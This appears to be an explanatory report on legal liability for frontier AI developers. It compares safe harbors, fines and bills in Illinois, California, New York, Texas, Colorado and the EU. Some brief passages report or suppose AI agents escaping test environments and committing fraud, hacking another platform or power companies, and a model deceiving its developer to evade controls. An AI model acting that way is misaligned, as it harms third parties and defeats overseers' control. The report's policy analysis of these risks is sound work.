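# Safe harbors and hard penalties as ways to enforce AI safety obligations

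## What are safe harbors and hard penalties?

Safe harbors and hard penalties are two legal tools for getting companies to take precautions. A safe harbor protects a firm from some liability if the firm meets stated conditions. A hard penalty is a fine or other sanction for breaking a mandatory duty, whether or not anyone was harmed. American internet companies have had safe harbors since the 1990s. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act shields online services from many copyright claims over what their users upload, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields them from many other claims over users' posts. Legislators are now deciding whether to use one or both tools for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models.

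Suppose a legislature wants every such developer to test new models for dangerous capabilities (helping a user build a biological weapon, for instance), to publish the results, and to report serious incidents to the state. It could write that duty in either of these ways:

A safe harbor can be written as a condition. Under such a rule, a developer that tests its model before release, publishes the results and reports every serious incident within 15 days owes no damages for harm the model later causes.

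> *As a mandate:* A developer shall test its model before release, publish the results and report every serious incident within 15 days. A developer that fails to do so shall pay the state up to $1 million per violation.

The work is the same under the condition and the mandate, but the consequences can differ. A developer that does none of the work but happens to injure no one pays nothing under the condition, because nobody has grounds to sue, but it still owes a fine under the mandate. If a developer does all of the work and its model kills people anyway, it owes the victims nothing under the condition. Under the mandate they can still sue, unless the legislature has separately barred their suits.

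Illinois legislators considered both a safe harbor and a mandate in the same session. The safe harbor, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, or SB 3444, would have freed a developer from liability for certain catastrophes if it published and followed a safety protocol, published a transparency report, and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill went back to a committee in May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's status page for *SB3444* (2026), and has not become law. The governor signed the mandate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, in July 2026.

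The label "safe harbor" is a poor guide to which rules are safe harbors. Davies (2026) points out in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors* that Congress almost never uses it in the title of a statute, although judges and commentators use it constantly. Under the working test in *The Truth About Safe Harbors* (Morse, 2025), a safe harbor establishes that particular facts comply with the law and bring no penalty, but does not settle whether other facts comply. A firm outside the harbor has not broken the law just by being outside it, but it has to defend itself in the ordinary way.

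### The liability in the background

Ordinary liability comes mostly from tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes tort liability as ambient, meaning that it exists unless a statute removes it. A firm's background liability is what it could have to pay under ordinary law if no safe harbor existed.

For AI developers, that liability is mainly for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable injury. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to them. According to an article in Lawfare, a company owes this duty of care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not they are customers. But the duty mostly covers physical injury and property damage. Ramakrishnan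 argues that if a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim under existing negligence doctrine.

Under strict liability, the responsible party must pay for an injury however careful they were. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the standard examples of a neighbor's dynamite and a neighbor's pet tiger, and would treat frontier AI development in much the same way. Ramakrishnan disagrees, partly because strict liability would discourage releases whose benefits go largely to people other than the developer. Some strict rules would also apply through product liability law if software counts as a "product", but no state court has clearly settled whether it does.

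Under either standard the victim must prove causation, and in negligence this means showing that the careless part of the developer's conduct led to the injury. If a developer skips its biological-weapons test and someone later uses an AI model to plan an attack, the victims have to show that the attacker used this developer's model and that the test would have led to a safeguard that prevented or reduced the harm. If the developer kept the model on its own servers, the victims may be able to use its logs to prove that the attacker used it. If the developer released the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, there may be no logs. Ramakrishnan notes that the causation rule can therefore perversely favor the riskier form of release.

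A victim who wins gets compensatory damages, which cover the loss. Courts can add punitive damages if the defendant showed reckless indifference to others' safety.

Civil penalties go to the state, which need not show that anyone was injured. An attorney general or a regulator usually brings the case, though legislators sometimes create a private right of action that lets individuals sue over a breach of the statute too. Only the state attorney general can collect fines under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53. The act preserves existing rights and remedies, so a Californian injured by a model can still sue for negligence.

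### The forms of a safe harbor

Immunity is the strongest form of safe harbor. If the developer meets the conditions, the claim fails, however careless the developer was. The developer normally has to show that it qualifies, but a judge can often decide that from documents and dismiss the case before the victim's lawyers have read any internal email. The RISE Act, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Senate, offers developers conditional immunity for errors that their AI products generate. SB 3444 also offers immunity, but its drafters did not specify who must prove that the developer followed its protocol or that it was not reckless. This is a large gap because the developer would hold most of the evidence.

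Drafters can also limit an immunity to harms below a certain size. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a full safe harbor against tort claims over users' misuse of a model, then considers a version in which ordinary liability would apply above some threshold of harm, such as $500 million in property damage.

With an affirmative defense, the firm must prove that it met every condition, often at trial and after handing over its records. If it succeeds, it pays nothing, even to a victim who has proved everything else. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the defense fails, so a developer that tested well but kept poor records would much prefer an immunity.

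A rebuttable presumption means the court assumes that the firm took due care unless the other side proves otherwise. This may help the firm less than it seems to, because the victim in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. The presumption matters mainly where the victim would otherwise get help with the proof. Ramakrishnan, for instance, wants courts to let a jury infer negligence from an egregious malfunction alone, such as a model encouraging a user to commit suicide. A strong statutory presumption of care would make that inference harder to draw.

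A presumption can come with demanding conditions or none. Under the European Union's AI Act, if a company applies the official technical standards, its system is presumed to meet the act's mandatory requirements, so this safe harbor is part of a mandate. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* automatically gives every defendant a presumption of reasonable care.

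Under a reduced penalty, a firm is still held responsible for the violation but is punished less. The regulator proves the violation, and the firm usually has to show that it qualifies for the reduction. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a system in which a firm that finds its own violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it faces a smaller penalty, or sometimes none, except in serious or bad-faith cases. Under Texas law, by contrast, a defendant is not liable at all if it discovered the violation through its own testing, and that clause doesn't require it to tell anyone or fix the fault.

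The weakest form is a cure period. In Texas, the attorney general must notify a firm in writing and then wait 60 days before suing. If the firm fixes the problem within that time, documents the fix and changes its internal policies, the attorney general cannot sue. If it doesn't, the attorney general still has to prove the violation in court. A cure period makes sense for a missing report, but not for a theft of model weights, which can't be undone 60 days later.

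### The features of a penalty

The figure usually quoted for a penalty is its maximum. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and the actual amount depends on severity. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million while the bill was pending, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Illinois allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

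How a court counts violations can matter more than the maximum penalty per violation. Texas sets a penalty of $2,000 to $40,000 a day for continuing violations. A year at the top rate comes to $14.6 million, far more than California's maximum for one violation. California has no daily rate, so if a developer ignored its own published safety framework for a year, a court would have to decide whether that was one violation or many.

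Penalties also differ in what state of mind, if any, the government has to prove. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to publish a required document owes a penalty whatever its reasons. The law is more lenient about false statements, exempting those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Texas requires the government to prove much more. Most of its prohibitions on private developers require proof of intent, such as building a system in order to discriminate unlawfully, and firms rarely write such intentions down.

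Finally, a fine deters a firm only to the extent that the firm expects to pay it. If an attorney general catches one breach in ten, a $1 million fine costs the firm an average of $100,000 per breach. Detection may well be the weak point in enforcing AI safety obligations. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) observe in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that outsiders cannot easily see many incidents involving generative AI and AI agents. For example, the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that a model wrote the malware. Illinois legislators tried to build some detection into SB 315 by requiring the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028.

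### Why a safe harbor is not a penalty in reverse

Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls tort liability the stick and immunity in exchange for audits and disclosures the carrot. Such a safe harbor is worth only as much as the liability it removes, so a firm that faces little liability has little reason to accept audits and disclosures in return.

In an example from Ramakrishnan, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion, and it can choose among three safety regimes. Since it cannot pay more than it owns, its expected liability is the chance of catastrophe times $5 billion, while society's expected loss is the same chance times $200 billion. The table assumes strict liability and ignores legal fees and reputation.

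| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Firm's expected liability | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

Without a safe harbor, the firm picks the basic regime, at a total cost of $60 million, though the comprehensive regime would be far better for everyone else. If the firm is offered immunity for adopting the advanced regime, it accepts, because that would cost only $50 million. If immunity requires the comprehensive regime, it declines, because that would cost $200 million. If immunity requires only some inexpensive paperwork, the firm accepts and loses its financial reason to pay even for the basic regime. Under negligence, a careful firm may owe nothing, so the background liability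 is even smaller and a safe harbor can induce less additional precaution.

A mandate lets the legislature require every covered developer to adopt the comprehensive regime, whether or not the developer agrees. But someone has to detect violations, and the penalty has to be large enough to make compliance worthwhile. This firm would not spend another $190 million to avoid a single $1 million fine, even if the fine were certain.

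A safe harbor that is optional on paper can be hard to decline in practice. Morse warns that people may treat conduct outside the harbor as illegal even though the rule doesn't address it, especially when cautious intermediaries apply the rule. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) cites a similar observation by Gornet and Maxwell that, in European product law, the presumption attached to official standards makes every other route to compliance slower and more expensive. If insurers or large customers insisted that developers use a safe harbor for AI, it might become nearly compulsory.

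### Honest safety practice

Safe harbors and hard penalties are both supposed to produce "honest safety practice", which here means real precautions and truthful disclosure. Precautions cover whether the developer ran the tests, acted on the results, and secured its model weights. Disclosure covers whether its public reports match its internal records and whether it tells the authorities about its failures. Precautions and disclosure have to be measured separately because a developer can do well on one and badly on the other.

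Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own safety framework commits one violation, and a developer that makes a materially false statement about its management of catastrophic risk commits a separate one.

The separation matters because the same legal pressure can push the two in opposite directions. The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to be careful, but also a reason not to look too hard for dangers. Ramakrishnan explains that a record of testing can show that the company knew of a danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. Schwarcz and Wolff saw something similar in cyber insurance. Insurers brought in lawyers early after a breach to shield information from later lawsuits, but did little to change the security controls that might have prevented the breach. Schwarcz and Wolff expect that greater liability for AI companies could likewise produce symbolic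 safeguards, or paper compliance, in which a company meets a rule's documentation requirements without taking the precautions the documents describe.

Outsiders can't reliably measure disclosure by counting reported incidents, because the count rises both when a developer reports its failures more honestly and when its models become more dangerous.

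## What liability shields have been offered to AI developers, and on what conditions?

The liability shields offered to AI developers cover different harms. Illinois's SB 3444 would protect them only from lawsuits over catastrophes, and the federal RISE Act only from lawsuits over mistakes in professional work. Neither bill has become law. A 2025 proposal by the policy researcher Dean Ball would protect developers when other people misuse their models. Texas and Colorado have passed some defenses, but these apply only when the state enforces its own AI statute.

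### Illinois SB 3444

The liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444 covers "critical harm", which the bill defines as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. The shield protects any developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing.

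The threshold can give a developer more protection when the harm is greater. If a model helps a terrorist kill 90 people and nobody else is hurt, the families can sue the developer for negligence, but if the same attack kills 100, the developer can be immune.

To qualify, the developer must publish a safety and security protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a transparency report at release. The protocol must summarize the developer's tests for critical harm, its thresholds for treating a model as dangerous, its mitigations, its security for unreleased weights and its plans for monitoring. But the developer chooses the tests and the thresholds, and the bill sets no level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. The protocol only has to state "whether and how" outsiders will assess it. The developer can redact trade secrets and other proprietary information.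 It can skip both documents for a model that it reasonably expects not to differ materially from one it has already evaluated in a similar way.

The bill creates no auditor or regulator, so nobody would check a developer's compliance until victims sued and a court examined it. The developer would lose its protection if it had not published the documents, had departed from its protocol before release, or had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The duty to follow the protocol ends at release, so a developer that stopped its promised monitoring a month later might well keep its immunity, unless a court found that reckless.

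A developer that already has a similar protocol can also take one of two shortcuts. It can agree to be bound by the safety requirements under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice for general-purpose models. The EU code's safety chapter commits developers to independent external evaluations of their models, with limited exceptions. Alternatively, the developer can sign an agreement that lets a federal agency study its models and publish information about the released ones. The agreement must let the agency evaluate the models, but the developer wouldn't have to pass the agency's tests.

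A developer also complies with SB 3444 if it complies with another state's "substantially similar" framework. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. If an Illinois court accepted that as similar enough, a developer would receive immunity in Illinois for doing what California already requires, and Illinois would get no additional precaution in return.

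Senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill in February 2026. The Illinois General Assembly status page shows that the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times before sending it back to the Assignments committee on May 22. Under its terms, the law would lapse as soon as the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

### The RISE Act

The RISE Act (*S. 2081*), which U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, deals with more ordinary accidents. If a doctor relied on a diagnostic model that misread a scan, the patient could not sue the developer for the error, because the doctor is a "learned professional" using the product to serve a client. The patient could still sue the doctor, who gets no such protection.

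Before deployment, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification. The card describes the training data sources, evaluation methods, performance, limitations and risk mitigations. The specification describes how the developer wants the model to behave. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures and appropriate uses.

These terms are stricter than the Illinois ones. A developer may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. The model card must be at least as rigorous as those of industry peers. That helps against an unusually secretive developer, but the standard weakens if the whole industry discloses less.

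The developer also has to update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a new and material failure. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. Linking protection to disclosure this way is sensible, but it has a weakness. Because the deadline for reporting a failure depends on when the developer discovers it, a developer that doesn't look for failures has less to report.

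No agency would check the documents, so the injured client's lawyers would have to. The immunity would override state law, but it would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and clients could still sue for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. Lummis's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and had not been enacted by its intended start date, December 1, 2025.

### Ball's private regulators and California SB 813

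Unlike either bill, Ball's proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would require developers to be checked before they receive protection. A legislature would create a commission to license several competing private regulators, each of which would publish its own technical standards for safety and security. A developer could choose a regulator, submit to a yearly audit, and receive a certificate granting immunity from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing the developer's models.

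The shield would not cover claims under statutes such as civil rights and consumer protection laws, or harm from the developer's own use of a model. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from its test environment and starts committing fraud online. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) describes a similar incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents undergoing a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The certificate Ball proposes would not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit by Hugging Face.

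A developer would lose its protection for conduct that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Its private regulator could also revoke the certificate if the developer stopped meeting the standards.

Because developers choose their own regulator, regulators could attract them by being lenient, leading to a race to the bottom. Ball's main safeguard is that the commission can revoke the license of a negligent regulator, such as one that ignored violations, and every developer certified by that regulator loses its protection. If a lax regulator certifies companies A and B, and B's model causes a major harm, A can lose its immunity too, which gives A a reason to avoid lax regulators. Ball also suggests requiring regulators' staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience.

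I̶t may be hard for the commission to use this power.

There are only a few frontier developers, so one private regulator might certify most of them. Revoking its license would then expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, so a commission might tolerate a lot of laxity first. Ball also leaves open whether a revocation would cover the disaster that prompted it. If it didn't, company B would keep its immunity for the harm it had already done.

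The proposal draws on *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, companies must choose a private regulator. Ball makes this optional, so private regulators must attract developers who could instead remain under ordinary liability.

Ball would also accept weaker protections. If immunity had a ceiling, developers could still get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care for harm above it. A neutral party would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit began. Alternatively, the presumption could replace immunity and cover all tort claims against certified developers. In that case, Ball expects some companies would decline to join.

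Ball's ceiling is roughly the reverse of SB 3444, which protects developers *above* a threshold of harm. His arrangement seems clearly better for catastrophic risks, because it keeps some financial pressure on developers when the potential harm is greatest.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, followed the same outline as Ball's proposal. The attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", and their certificates would have given developers a defense in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. In its 2025 session, the legislature passed SB 53, a mandate backed by fines, but not SB 813.

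SB 3444, the RISE Act and Ball's full safe harbor overlap very little. The table applies them to four invented accidents, assuming the developer met every condition and was not reckless or grossly negligent.

| Accident | SB 3444 | RISE Act | Ball's full safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses a model to build a biological weapon and kills 150 people | Immune | Can be sued | Immune |
| The same attack kills 40 people and injures nobody else | Can be sued | Can be sued | Immune |
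| A doctor relies on a model's mistaken dose and a patient dies | Can be sued | Immune | Probably can be sued, since the doctor did not misuse the model |
| A developer's own agent, running a released model without supervision, hacks power companies and does $2 billion of property damage | Immune | Can be sued | Can be sued |

Only SB 3444 would protect a developer that lost control of its own system.

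### The Texas and Colorado defenses

Texas's AI law gives firms a presumption of reasonable care, a 60-day period to cure violations, and protection for violations they find through their own testing. These provisions apply to cases the attorney general brings under the law, and they don't stop an injured person from suing for negligence. A developer is also not liable under the law if somebody else used its system in a prohibited way.

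Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, addressed discrimination by "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. A developer that met the law's documentation and disclosure duties received a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. The developer also had an affirmative defense if it found a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, fixed it, and otherwise followed a recognized risk management framework. This defense was more demanding than the Texas clause because it required the developer to fix the violation. Lawmakers postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 and later revised it.

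### The case for a shield

Ball argues that tort law is a poor way to set standards for frontier developers. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement, so courts would produce few precedents on what reasonable care requires. When a case did reach trial, a judge and jury with no expertise in AI would set the first standards, based on whichever accident came first. One bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China.

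Ball cites estimates that tort victims receive about half of what courts award, compared with 85% under the federal vaccine injury program. Lawyers also tend to sue the richest company, which may not be the most culpable. For example, Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup marketed mainly to Westerners, ran partly on an Anthropic model. If a business had used Manus carelessly and hurt someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue.

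Ball also compares AI to the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks general intelligence has so many foreseeable misuses that developers could be liable for almost anything. But AI developers have more control than phone companies, since they can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and, if they run it on their own servers, watch for misuse. Ball also acknowledges that many of the industries with this kind of protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, which supports granting immunity in return for real oversight but not for a few documents on a website.

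Private regulators could update their standards faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and they could write separate standards for models with downloadable weights. Joining is voluntary, so developers that found the standards useless could stay out. But a developer with few assets, or one whose models leave no logs for victims to use as evidence, has less to fear from lawsuits and so less reason to join, however dangerous its models are.

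OpenAI supported SB 3444. Its spokesperson said the approach reduces the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). The company also pointed to its work with lawmakers in California and New York on safety frameworks and penalties for noncompliance, so it was not asking for shields to replace all mandates.

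### The opposition to SB 3444

Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", as Munis reported. His description overstates the bill's scope, since developers would remain liable for smaller harms and for harms they caused recklessly or intentionally. Anthropic backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required public safety and child protection plans, set up incident reporting, and made developers liable for certain harms to children.

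Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected that the law does not usually require victims of highly dangerous activities to show intent or recklessness, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case about AI. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability for frontier developers, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for very little.

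Weil's objection seems right to me

sure the bill by what the public would get in return. A shield is worth considering if it leads developers to do safety work that they would otherwise skip. SB 3444 would mostly reward them for describing work that they had chosen themselves.

### The federal dispute of September 2026

On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the government should not "give these labs a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for". His reason was that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). According to Bessent, the companies were offering to slow down together if they first got a liability waiver.

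That description treated two different requests as one. Days earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), had called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", citing antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. An article in Lawfare explains that a pause agreed among AI companies could look like an agreement to limit output, which courts may condemn without considering its justification.

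An antitrust waiver would let rival companies discuss safety without being sued for colluding, and it would not take away any claim from the victims of an AI-enabled attack. SB 3444, a liability shield, would take away such claims. Anthropic opposed the shield, while its chief executive sought the antitrust waiver. OpenAI supported SB 3444. Its global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company did not currently think an antitrust waiver was necessary, according to Wright (2026), in *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*.

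Wright's article nonetheless presents Bessent's remarks as a response to Amodei's "narrow waiver". Pringle reported that Bessent repeated the charge on CNBC on September 21, saying the companies wanted a "liability shield".

Critics have raised separate objections to an antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of requests for one. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout argues that companies can share safety information without permission to collude, and that a cartel could escape the usual pressures of liability. She expects liability to work partly through investors, who will not fund a product if its legal risk is too high.

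Bessent and Teachout are right that a broad exemption would remove a reason for developers to be careful. But ordinary liability is a weaker guarantee of safety than Bessent suggested, because victims may be unable to prove that a developer caused their harm, and a developer can't pay more than it owns. President Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Without new federal rules, developers' care would depend heavily on the threat of lawsuits.

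### Bills that would increase liability

Some opponents of liability shields want to strengthen the threat of liability. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has written two model bills for legislators to adapt.

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) summarizes the strict liability bill, which is nearly the opposite of SB 3444. If a frontier model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, its developer would have to pay however careful it had been. A developer that released the model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those involving modified versions. Victims could sue individually or as a class, and the attorney general could seek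 civil penalties.

This would spare victims from having to prove negligence, but not from the limits of the developer's wealth.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would also cover smaller harms. It would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider the developer's testing, its security, its safeguards against misuse and whether people could realistically intervene to stop the model. Complying with a regulation or a voluntary standard would not by itself defeat a claim. A developer could presumably show the court a certificate from one of Ball's private regulators, but it would not end the case.

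The bill also addresses developers' fear that their safety records will be used against them in court. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer could not produce them, the court could assume the worst about whatever the missing records would have covered. Keeping no records would therefore also be risky, although developers could still worry about what their records showed.

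Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring liability claims when the systems harmed them (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Senators from both parties have also called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that people misuse or that go rogue (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). If any of these proposals became law, developers would face more liability, and a safe harbor with demanding conditions would become more attractive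 to them.

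## What penalties do frontier developers face for breaking safety duties?

Legislators have had more success with mandates than with liability bills. California, New York and Illinois have enacted mandates for frontier developers, and the EU's AI Act contains another. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the heaviest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law.

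New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became milder as it was revised. An early New York State Senate draft would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required a yearly outside audit, and let the attorney general seek court orders as well as fines. The governor negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no release ban or audit duty. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

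| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (most capable general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents | As in California, plus filing ownership details with the state | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, keep models secure, report serious incidents |
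| Reporting deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
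| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Can victims sue for a breach? | No | No | No | No |

Victims can still sue under ordinary law because the New York and Illinois laws, like SB 53, preserve existing rights and remedies. A victim's lawyer could presumably use a broken safety promise as evidence of negligence.

The state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the EU's threshold is a tenth of that. The AI Act also covers a wider set of harms, including violations of fundamental rights. The Commission can fine a developer only if it shows that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. But it can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, while the penalty sections of the state laws list only fines.

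Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about its risks, fails to report an incident, or departs from its own framework. New York penalizes the same violations, and Illinois adds failure to hire an auditor.

These fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold still has to publish a basic report on it and report critical safety incidents, but the penalty sections set no fine for failing to do either. A startup that has raised billions of dollars but has no product to sell could ignore those duties without much legal risk.

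Few events trigger the seemingly strict reporting deadlines. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) shows that SB 53 treats the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. New York and Illinois use the same definition. If foreign spies stole a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, that clause would not require the developer to report the theft. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts as a critical safety incident only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

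Pho (2026) writes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. The EU's code of practice is stricter here. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of model weights, even if nobody has been hurt.

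### Fines for breaking your own promises

SB 53 requires each large developer to write its own framework and follow it. The law does not limit how dangerous a model may be or specify which tests a developer must run. This gives legal force to promises that companies used to make voluntarily, but it also seems to reward them for promising as little as possible.

Suppose developer A promises that outside biologists will test every new model for four weeks, and that it will hold back any model that helps novices make a dangerous virus. Developer B promises to "assess biological risks and apply appropriate mitigations". A competitor is about to launch, so both companies release their models after five days of testing. A has committed a violation and B probably hasn't, although they took the same precautions. A's lawyers will therefore want its next framework to make vaguer promises, like B's.

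A could also weaken its framework before the launch. The New York and Illinois laws, like SB 53, require it to publish any material change with a justification, but they allow 30 days, so the public might learn about the change only after the model is out.

Developers have to publish their frameworks, so journalists, researchers and customers can compare them and ask a developer why it promises less than its competitors. This can discourage developers from writing vague frameworks if they care about the criticism, but it helps much less if every developer is vague, because then none stands out. Developers can also redact material to protect trade secrets or security, though they have to describe and justify the redactions.

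The law does require certain content. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" a list of topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its mitigations. B therefore couldn't publish an empty framework, but it could describe its approach to thresholds at length without committing to stop at any of them.

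New York's wording is better. It requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, so the attorney general could argue that B's framework is too thin to comply, which would itself be a violation. The early New York draft was better still because it required enough detail for an outsider to check readily whether the developer had done what it said. That requirement would have dealt with much of the problem, but it is missing from the amended act.

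Illinois relies on an outside audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor gets access to unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the developer or receive a fee that depends on the findings. The auditor reports material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

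The auditor only checks whether the developer complied with the act, which doesn't say how safe a framework has to be, so B would probably pass. The auditor can recommend improvements to policies and processes, but only to bring the developer into compliance. An audit could even make vagueness more attractive, because it raises the odds that somebody catches A.

The objection seems largely right about SB 53. Fining developers for broken promises should make their public statements more truthful, but it also gives them an incentive to promise less. That incentive may be weak in practice because a $1 million fine is small for these companies. If California raised the fine without requiring specific commitments, developers would have a stronger incentive to be vague.

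### What the EU code offers its signatories

Developers that offer the most capable models in the EU, wherever they are based, also write their own frameworks, but with more outside direction. The AI Act states their duties broadly, and the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups. Developers that sign it must, among other things, define measurable risk levels based on what their models can do and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework. They still have a lot of say over where to set those levels.

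Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

In return, a signatory can more easily show that it is obeying the act. It can point to the code until official technical standards are ready, while a company that hasn't signed has to convince the Commission that it has found another adequate method. The Commission has also said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that other companies may get more requests for information. If the Commission fines a signatory, it has to take the company's commitments under the code into account when setting the amount.

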